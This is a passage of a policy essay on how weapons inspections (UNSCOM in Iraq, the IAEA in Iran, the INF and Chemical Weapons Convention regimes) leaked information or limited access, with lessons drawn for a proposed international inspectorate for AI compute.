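An inspectorate for AI compute might also have to borrow its experts, since many of the people who understand large training clusters work for American or Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would formalize the flow of information back to the US and Chinese governments.

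### Two eavesdropping operations

The United States took part in two eavesdropping operations in Iraq. UNSCOM agreed to the first but, according to press reports, knew nothing about the second.

The agreed operation began after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described how much Iraq was still hiding. Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners, which Israel supplied. Ekéus approved the missions in 1996. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the inspectors recorded coded traffic from Saddam's security services and delivered it by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Some messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The decoded messages arrived too late to help during those inspections, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment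 worked.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with hidden automatic ones, which sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. American officials said that inspectors would have been in danger if Iraq had caught them with the scanners. Time also reported that the British were tired of going through thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to get control of the intelligence.

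Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and only Duelfer and the new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, could see them. Washington kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. US officials insisted they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. According to Lippman and Gellman, UNSCOM had no way of knowing whether that was true, although staff who had doubts were allowed to visit the NSA and look at raw material.

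Using foreign operators was no safeguard either. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that Washington required the equipment to be run by a foreigner with an American security clearance. In practice this favoured operators from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share signals intelligence with the United States.

The other operation used UNSCOM's cameras, which watched Iraqi weapons plants and recorded onto tapes that staff had to drive out and collect. In 1996 the United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures live to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. The technicians it sent were intelligence officers, who hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Washington Post revealed this in March 1999, citing "knowledgeable U.S. officials", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on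 Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Barton Gellman, the Post reporter who investigated the affair, said most of the intercepted material had nothing to do with banned weapons.

A rival has already used a monitoring device to collect more than the inspectorate had agreed to. It was able to do this because the inspectorate wanted live data instead of tapes.

### What officials admitted

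The American government's account changed within two days. On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security services. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials that day acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspectors' work. They denied working with UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's guards as part of an effort to overthrow him. They also admitted that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams for three years, but denied that the United States had directed UNSCOM's intelligence work (Institute for Palestine Studies, 1999). By 8 January officials had confirmed the radio monitoring and conceded that the United States had kept some of the results for itself.

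Butler answered the charge of spying with "Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, 1999). He also denied to The Boston Globe that he had let the United States take charge of a UN operation. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), UN secretary-general Kofi Annan rejected what unnamed confidants had told the Post about his state of mind, namely that he was "convinced" of things and "aware of facts". His statement is easy to mistake for a denial of the spying itself.

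When the report on the hidden antennas appeared, Ekéus called the operation a fatal lack of judgement. Butler said it would have been wrong if it had happened. The evidence for the operation is weaker than for the radio scanners because it comes mainly from anonymous officials.

Ritter's most serious charge has even weaker support. He claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officers was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News reported this but noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims. Two decades later, Coe and Vaynman treat the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams as established, but say only that the CIA "reportedly" used the visits to coordinate with plotters.

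### The guards who hid the weapons

Kamel revealed that the Special Security Organization (SSO) and the Special Republican Guard ran the effort to conceal Iraq's weapons. They also protected Saddam and his palaces, using the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. UNSCOM therefore could not listen for messages about concealment without also hearing messages about Saddam's security. Ekéus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

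UNSCOM's tactics made the overlap worse. In a campaign Ritter called "Shake the Tree", inspectors arrived unannounced at a sensitive site while the U-2 photographed any sudden movements and the scanners recorded the radio traffic. This was a sensible way to find hidden weapons, but it also showed how Saddam's guards reacted to an emergency, which someone planning a coup would want to know.

Much of the later evidence about Saddam's motives comes from Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studied Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of his findings, Saddam and senior officials discussed on tape whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The hardest negotiations concerned the palaces and the SSO, and almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Saddam's fear was reasonable, because the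 United States was running a covert campaign at the time to help Iraqis overthrow him.

The pattern of obstruction alone would not prove this, because the SSO's offices were also the natural place to hide weapons documents. The tapes are better evidence, since they record the reason Iraqi leaders gave one another in private. They also count against the leading alternative explanation, that Saddam kept the inspectors guessing to deter Iran and his enemies at home. But self-protection does not explain everything Iraq did, since until 1995 it was also concealing most of its biological weapons programme.

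US officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. A few intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting himself, but senior officials took little notice. In September 1997, for example, inspectors making a surprise visit to a food laboratory seized documents on SSO letterhead about biological work, which mentioned a bacterium Iraq had once weaponised. Frontline presented the documents as the first hard evidence that the SSO was developing biological weapons. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so the documents probably had a more innocent explanation. The SSO protected Saddam, so it had an obvious reason to test food for dangerous bacteria.

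Coe and Vaynman argue that without the transparency–security tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The tradeoff may explain less than they claim. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) points out that American governments wavered throughout the 1990s between disarming Iraq and removing its regime. If Saddam believed that Washington would keep up the sanctions and the plots against him whatever he did, he had little reason to cooperate even with inspectors who could keep Iraq's secrets.

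Compute inspectors would face the same overlap in a data centre where an intelligence agency ran work alongside a declared training run. If the host refused them entry to part of the building, the monitoring state could not tell from the refusal whether the host was hiding a forbidden run or protecting the agency's work.

### Did the inspectors' information help choose the targets?

On 15 December 1998, Butler reported that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised. Two days earlier, expecting a negative report, the United States and Britain had ordered their forces to attack on the 16th (Arms Control Association). The official aims of the four-day campaign, Operation Desert Fox, were "degrading" Iraq's weapons programmes and "diminishing" the threat to its neighbours.

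A month later, the defence analyst William Arkin broke down the target list in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, using figures from the US military.

| Official category | Targets | Hit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Palaces, intelligence headquarters, state television |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 | Missile research centres |
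| Weapons "security" | 18 | 18 | Headquarters and barracks of the SSO and Special Republican Guard |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Corps and division headquarters |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | Part of an oil refinery's distribution system |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Bases for helicopters and suspected drones |
| Air defences | 34 | 24 | No examples given |

Arkin sorts a few sites differently and counts 49 of the 100 targets as part of the regime, compared with 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The four-day campaign hit about 20 sites associated with protecting Saddam, compared with two in the whole 1991 war. The official list therefore leaves little doubt that the campaign largely targeted the regime's security forces. Because those forces had hidden weapons, planners could list their barracks under weapons "security".

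The source of the planners' information is much less certain. Arkin had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. He reports that the folders UNSCOM prepared for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders used by pilots and missile crews. He adds that UNSCOM had listed irreplaceable equipment at suspected missile plants, and that losing that equipment would set back any attempt to build longer-range missiles. If he is right, the inspectors' records helped show which buildings mattered and what inside them was hard to replace, which are two of the main things an attacker needs to know. But his sources are anonymous, and he does not publish any of the folders.

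As an example, Ritter cites a photograph American briefers showed of a barracks in Tikrit where bombs had hit the places the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Ritter says that nobody outside Iraq knew about the barracks until his team found it, and that only someone who had been inside could have known the sleeping arrangements. Butler strongly doubted that the Pentagon would have relied on any single source for something as serious as targeting, but said that neither he nor Ritter could know for certain.

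Other sources could have supplied some of the same details. Kamel, who had commanded the SSO, had talked to the CIA, and the United States had spent seven years photographing Iraq from above. Intercepts were another possible source. Officials admitted to Time that the NSA's devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, but one said the information had "helped us only moderately". The officials had reason to understate its value. Ritter was by then in a public quarrel with the government and under investigation by the FBI, which gave him reason to exaggerate it.

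Information obtained through UNSCOM probably helped select or confirm some of the targets, but the public evidence does not show that any particular building would have escaped attack without it.

Inspections may have helped with targeting even when they only confirmed what planners already suspected. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, would bomb only sites that intelligence had identified with a high degree of certainty. If that meant 90%, a visit that raised confidence in a building from 80% to 95% would have put it on the target list. According to Arkin, planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not identify them precisely enough. After years of inspections, the United States knew more about Saddam's guards than about any remaining weapons.

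The bombing also ended the inspections. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just before the attack, and Iraq did not let them back. It is unclear whether the eavesdropping ended too. Time reported that the departing staff took the devices out in their baggage, while Lippman and Gellman found signs that the monitoring continued.

### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, according to The Washington Institute. The resolution made the new inspectors international civil servants, who under the UN Charter may not take instructions from any government. The UN paid their salaries out of Iraq's oil revenue, so no inspector had to stay on a government payroll. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted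 that UNMOVIC give them none in return.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years before admitting it in November 2002. The inspectors got into many sensitive sites, including a presidential palace, before they left in March 2003. Nothing like the hidden antennas has come to light from those few months. But Iraq cooperated because an army on its borders was threatening to invade, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it trusted the new rules. In January 2003 Saddam publicly accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too.

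UNMOVIC's ban on passing information to governments could not stop the United States from studying pictures taken by its own U-2 aircraft, which UNMOVIC still relied on. A government may also share less intelligence if it gets nothing in return. Blix complained in December 2002 that the United States and Britain were not giving him enough.

UNMOVIC's greater independence did not make the United States more willing to believe its results. In January 2003, MERIP noted that neither the United States nor Britain had acknowledged anything positive from the inspections. Blix later told the Arms Control Association that American military circles had paid little attention to either commission's reports, and would not have expected to come across chemical weapons if they had. A compute secretariat could copy UNMOVIC's rules on pay and one-way intelligence fairly easily, but it would also have to persuade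 both governments to accept its findings over those of their own spies.

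## Nuclear safeguards and the strikes on Iran

The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq worked in a defeated country under special rules. Nuclear safeguards, the usual model for a compute inspectorate, are routine and rest on a treaty that most countries have joined, but safeguarded sites have been bombed too. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Israel could have found the reactor without inspectors' help, because the sale was public and the building was large. It attacked because it did not believe that inspections would stop Iraq from making a bomb.

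In Iran the timing was much more suspicious. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days after inspectors visited one of them. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, a day after the agency reported where Iran had stored some of its most sensitive uranium. Critics of the agency charge that inspectors leaked secrets, that its published reports revealed where targets were, and that its findings gave the attackers a justification.

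### The strikes of June 2025

Power stations typically run on uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up less than 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60%. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency estimates that about 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further.

Inspectors had been seeing less of Iran's programme for years. Iran accepted unusually wide monitoring under a 2015 deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra access in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium.

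In November 2024 the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors asked for a full assessment of Iran's past and present nuclear work by the following spring, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Director General Rafael Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025. Its main finding, quoted in Iran International's *IAEA says Iran ran undeclared nuclear program using unreported material* (2025), was that three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency had no credible sign that such a programme was still going on. On 12 June the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material.

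The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and that inspectors could examine the design there. The inspectors arranged a visit for the next day. Israel started bombing on 13 June, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June by attacking three nuclear sites, and the campaign ended on 24 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the dates for Isfahan. It also records inspectors' last visits to the enrichment plants, which were on 10 June at Fordow and on 27 May and 11 June at the two plants at Natanz.

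Israel probably did not choose the date because of the Isfahan visit. The agency arranged the visit only the day before, and a campaign of that size takes much longer to prepare. The agency had inspectors in Iran when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw them all. Their presence did not stop the attack, though a government might be more cautious about attacking if the inspectors were its own citizens.

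Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material. Kelsey Davenport reports in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) that Iran told the agency on 16 June it had taken the measures. Iran has never told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which may have moved before the war. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Associated Press, describes a 9 June image, from an Airbus satellite rather than inspectors, of a truck carrying 18 blue containers, thought to hold highly enriched uranium, into the Isfahan nuclear centre.

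### The uranium in the Isfahan tunnels

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025, then agreed new inspection procedures with Grossi in Cairo in September. Inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities that autumn, but Iran did not let them into any site that Israel or the United States had bombed. On 20 November the Board instructed Grossi to include the "locations" of Iran's uranium in his reports, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

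Grossi's next report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), is dated 27 February. It identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a store for uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and describes regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency had never before reported where Iran kept uranium enriched to 60%. The report was confidential, but Reuters obtained its contents within hours. The United States and Israel attacked the next day.

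Taken alone, this sequence looks damning, but there is good evidence that the report did not cause the attack. The United States had already massed forces in the region, as Kiprinform's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections of all nuclear sites* notes, and diplomats had already told reporters about the tunnels. American forces had bombed the tunnel entrances in June 2025, eight months before the report. And the opening strikes on 28 February did not target nuclear facilities. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit military command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. (Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf the following day.)

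In March, Iran reported attacks on several nuclear sites. The IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a heavy-water plant at Khondab in satellite images, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the attackers also hit the Isfahan complex again, but the IAEA does not mention Isfahan in its account of the damage that spring.

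The location might have been more useful for a raid. President Trump suggested that American troops might seize the uranium, which Iran keeps in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. On 9 March, during the war, Grossi publicly estimated that a little over 200 kg of the 60% material was underground at Isfahan. The store is too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb to reach, but anyone planning to send in troops would need to know how much was there. The United States probably learned little from Grossi, since an American intelligence official told The New York Times that it and Israel were watching the site and would very likely notice any attempt to move the uranium.

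### Did inspectors leak secrets?

The agency's rules require it to keep what inspectors learn confidential. Iran has accused it of passing documents to Israel (*Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an online encyclopaedia article), but there is little public evidence for this. Nobody has publicly traced a bombed building to a particular inspector or leaked document. In the Iraqi case, American officials eventually admitted collecting intelligence through the inspectors, but that was years after the eavesdropping started, so the lack of a similar admission about Iran is only mildly reassuring.

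Iran also claims that the agency's May 2025 assessment relied on Israeli misinformation, according to The Media Line's *Iran Denounces UN Nuclear Watchdog Report*. Even if this were true, it would not mean that Israel had learned anything from inspectors.

In November 2026 Iran wrote to the agency about a new American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the agency had to make sure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited the information it held (Liechtenstein 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The offer suggests that American intelligence still has gaps in what it knows about Iran, whatever it gets from the agency. But it also gives anyone who has worked on Iran's programme, or inspected it, a financial incentive to disclose what they know.

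The agency says that information has also leaked to Iran. In May 2025 it told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents (NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). The documents included questions that inspectors intended to ask on future visits (Institute for Science and International Security, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*). Grossi said the incident dated back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). Iran called the accusation "slanderous" and said that the agency had presented no evidence (Francois Murphy, Reuters).

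A host that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers, or clean up a room before inspectors ask to see it. The incident also makes Iran's charge more plausible. If Iran could obtain the agency's secrets, a better-funded intelligence service might have done so too, without the help of a disloyal inspector. A compute secretariat would have to guard against both kinds of theft, since either government could try to steal the other's register or find out what the inspectors suspected about its own sites.

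### Did published reports locate the targets?

The agency sends its quarterly reports on Iran to all its member states, including Israel. Journalists often get copies the same day, and the Board usually releases the text about a week later. The reports list each declared facility by name and town, the number of centrifuges, the enrichment levels each plant produces and the size of the uranium stock, but they contain no coordinates or floor plans.

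These figures would help an attacker rank sites more than find them. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed Fordow in 2009 after their intelligence services discovered it. But satellite images cannot show how highly a plant buried in a mountain is enriching its uranium. Before the strikes, Fordow was producing most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency knew what was happening there because inspectors visited. Although Israeli and American intelligence may have known it too, the agency's knowledge of Fordow is still the best argument that inspection data helped the attackers.

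If inspections made a site more likely to be attacked, the sites that inspectors knew best should have suffered most, but the record is mixed.

| Site | Inspectors' access beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow enrichment plant | Visited on 10 June 2025 | The United States bombed it on 22 June 2025 |
| Natanz pilot enrichment plant | Visited on 11 June 2025 | Israel bombed it on 13 June 2025 |
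| Centrifuge workshops in Karaj and Tehran | None since February 2021 | Israel hit both in June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never visited | Iran says that it came under attack |
| "Pickaxe" site, under construction near Natanz | Never visited | No sign of a strike by 10 March 2026 |
| Tehran Research Reactor | Visited on 18 May 2025 | Unharmed in June 2025 |
| Bushehr power station | Visited regularly | Unharmed in June 2025; in 2026 an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor |

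Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency counts 13 of them as unaffected by the June 2025 strikes. The attackers seem to have chosen sites by function, hitting plants that enrich or process uranium and avoiding working reactors, where a strike could spread radioactive material. Pickaxe may have escaped because it is even deeper than Fordow. The sites are too few and too different for the comparison to rule out that inspection data helped the attackers, but it gives no sign that sites were targeted because they were inspected.

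The Iran case also gives no sign that secrecy protected the sites. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for four years before Israel hit them. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, though diplomats think it is in the tunnels there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran's account is right, the attackers hit this plant even though no inspector had ever seen it.

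The International Atomic Energy Agency had monitored Iran's production of centrifuge parts under the 2015 nuclear deal, so it still knew the workshops' addresses after Iran shut its inspectors out. But Israel may have found the buildings through its own spies.

Declaring a site early can also give an attacker more time. The agency's current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, the information was due about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped following the current rule in 2021, though the agency insists Iran had no right to do so. Early notice helps inspectors understand a plant before equipment fills it, but it also helps an attacker who wants to destroy the plant before it starts up, as Israel did at Osirak. A compute agreement that required governments to register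 data centres before construction would involve the same tradeoff, at least for sites that construction permits and satellite images did not already reveal.

The agency's public statements might also have helped the attackers judge the damage. During the bombing in June 2025, Grossi gave updates on which buildings had been hit, including signs of direct hits on Natanz's underground halls. He relied on commercial satellite images, so the attackers probably had better ones.

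### Did the findings supply a justification?

Iran says that the IAEA's May 2025 assessment was politically motivated and prompted the attacks. Darya Dolzikova examines this claim in *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* (2025), published by RUSI, a British defence research institute. She distinguishes the agency's technical staff from its Board, where governments vote. The accusation of political motives has some merit when applied to the Board, because the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the finding of non-compliance, the vote was not unanimous, and the United States bombed Iran ten days after it. But Dolzikova finds the accusation against the staff unconvincing. They had raised concerns for many years, under several directors general, and the May assessment did not itself declare Iran in non-compliance.

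She also notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. But governments do not always give their real reasons, and the Board's finding may have made the strikes easier to defend abroad. It is hard to test whether Israel would have attacked without the finding.

At other times, the attackers have acted without support from the agency's findings. According to Davenport, Trump offered no evidence for his claim that Iran's nuclear programme posed an imminent threat in February 2026, and the agency repeated that it had seen no sign of a structured weapons programme. Dolzikova recalls a similar case in March 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States still invaded.

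Refusing inspections can also help justify an attack. The agency could not say that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful, partly because Iran had restricted access and had not answered the agency's questions. Dolzikova thinks such secrecy makes other governments more likely to suspect a weapons programme. But she thinks it is far from clear that full openness would have prevented the attacks. She warns that other states may conclude from the strikes that cooperation won't protect their nuclear sites, and may even help an enemy choose targets or justify an attack.

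### Why Iran keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites

By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in early construction. The agency stopped its inspections when the war began on the 28th, and has since inspected only Bushehr. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in September he said that the agency had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026)), and in October he urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

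Iran objected in November that the United States sits on the Board and so will learn what inspectors find, and that nobody can guarantee it won't use the information for further attacks, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. This is a stronger argument than the claim that inspections caused the first attacks. A collapsed tunnel entrance is visible from above, but an inspector inside could report which machines still worked and how much uranium had survived, which would be valuable to a government considering a second strike.

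The agency answers that a state can't suspend its safeguards obligations or make them depend on the removal of threats. Grossi has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. In February 2026, for example, the agency proposed to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran if Iran did not want to start at the plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspections.

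It is hard to tell from Iran's behaviour whether it fears another strike or is hiding the uranium. Either motive would lead it to open Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, and to close the sites where the highly enriched material may be. Iran could have both motives, since hidden uranium is useful in negotiations as well as for a bomb.

The dispute has not progressed since. In November, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry said that cooperation would not improve while the situation lasted (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). In early December, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no inspectors in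 the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

### What the agency can no longer account for

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

| Enrichment level or form | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Gas, up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
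| Gas, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The agency can no longer say how much of this uranium still exists or where it is. By its own standards it should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by early December 2026 it had been unable to do so for almost 18 months.

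If Grossi's estimate for Isfahan is right, about 240 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% was somewhere else or no longer existed. The strikes may have destroyed some of it at Natanz or Fordow. At 42 kg per bomb, 240 kg would be enough for five bombs.

The agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuges before the war. Iran's three older enrichment plants held more than 20,000, but inspectors have not seen the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct how many they produced. This makes the missing uranium more worrying, because Iran could have centrifuges at an undeclared site.

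The attackers have also lost a source of information. Until June 2025, the United States could read a careful measurement of Iran's uranium every three months, and now it is offering money to informants. An attacker may therefore be able to use verification data to choose targets only once, because the host is likely to stop providing it afterwards.

A similar gap would be harder to repair in a compute agreement. Inspectors who return to Iran can weigh whatever uranium they find, even if they can't prove that none is missing. At a data centre, they can count the chips but can't learn from them everything that was run in the meantime. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s left unmonitored for 18 months could do about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 180 times the limit for a single training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The operator could also have copied any resulting model to another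 site.

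## Limiting what inspectors see and keep

Iran keeps inspectors out of its bombed plants partly because it expects the United States to learn whatever they see. Other governments have had the same worry, so several treaties restrict what inspectors may look at, which equipment they may use and what they may take home. Each restriction also makes it easier for a cheating state to hide a violation.

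### Why the United States dropped "anytime, anywhere"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, about 2,700 in total. Satellites could count fixed silos, but these missiles had launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed letting inspectors enter almost any missile-related facility at any time.

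The Soviet Union refused, so American officials did not have to think hard about living under the rule themselves until a treaty looked likely. Coe and Vaynman describe an intense debate inside the Reagan administration over letting Soviet inspectors visit sites that held secrets about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing. The CIA advised giving up all on-site inspections. Critics called the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

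By 1987 the two governments had partly swapped positions. The chief Soviet negotiator complained that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, and offered to let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. But the United States wanted to keep some of its own sites out of the inspections, and this was one of the most contentious issues in the last month of talks. An American government that demands access to Chinese data centres may likewise become less keen on inspections once it has to list its own.

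The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, counts 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side. National escorts met each team on arrival and stayed with it throughout. The head of the FBI chose the deputy director for counterintelligence at the agency that ran the American inspections and escorted the Soviet ones. Because of the site limit, inspectors could not search for any missiles hidden at unlisted sites, and both governments had to rely on their own intelligence to find them.

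### One X-ray at one factory gate

The hardest case was the missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history. Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have revealed one of the newest Soviet missiles to the Americans.

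Instead, up to 30 Americans lived outside the factory, patrolled its fence and X-rayed the railcars as they left. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (1989) limited the X-ray to the 307 cm cylindrical section of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 cm at one end and 7 cm at the other. Even there, the middle 139 cm was hidden, and the inspectors saw only strips along the top and bottom of the missile, where the curve at each end of the casing showed how long the stage was.

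Soviet staff marked the points on the railcar where the beam had to start and stop. They could shield the rest of the missile, and they placed radiation detectors on the outside to check that the beam had not strayed. If the image was too wide, the Americans had to erase it and scan again. The Americans could also choose eight canisters a year and look inside from one end.

The host could also study the inspectors' tools. The memorandum required the inspecting state to bring three of the radiation detectors used at other sites. The host chose one to buy and examine for 30 days, and the other two went into a store that neither side could open alone. Any device found to be capable of something the treaty did not require had to leave the country.

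The two sides took two years to agree on these rules, which nearly failed at first. Justin Lifflander, a former inspector, describes the dispute in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready. The Soviets disagreed, partly because they worried about which design details it would reveal. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate, and the two sides watched it together for nine days while their governments argued. Soviet staff finally opened the canister, the inspectors saw the three stages of an SS-25, and the missile left unscanned. Regular scanning began by the end of the month, though the Soviets later complained that some images were several centimetres too large.

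The system still had gaps. If the X-ray machine broke down and the Americans could not fix it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan unless the Soviets had caused the fault. Vehicles shorter than 14 metres could pass without a search, so a missile in pieces might have got through. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but they accepted the risk because a few hidden missiles would matter less than the secrets a stricter system would expose on both sides.

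### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, comes closer to "anytime, anywhere". It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

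In return, the host can limit what the inspectors see. The Convention's Verification Annex lets it remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. The host can also use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings and see only those. It must still allow the "greatest degree of access" it can, and must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that anything it has covered does not violate the Convention. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

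A separate Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to the information afterwards. Inspectors should take away as little as they can. Photographs and plans that they need only for one site may stay locked up there. As far as possible, the secretariat has to store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility. This last rule would be valuable in a compute agreement, because a stolen file about an unnamed data centre is of little use for targeting unless the chip count reveals which site it is.

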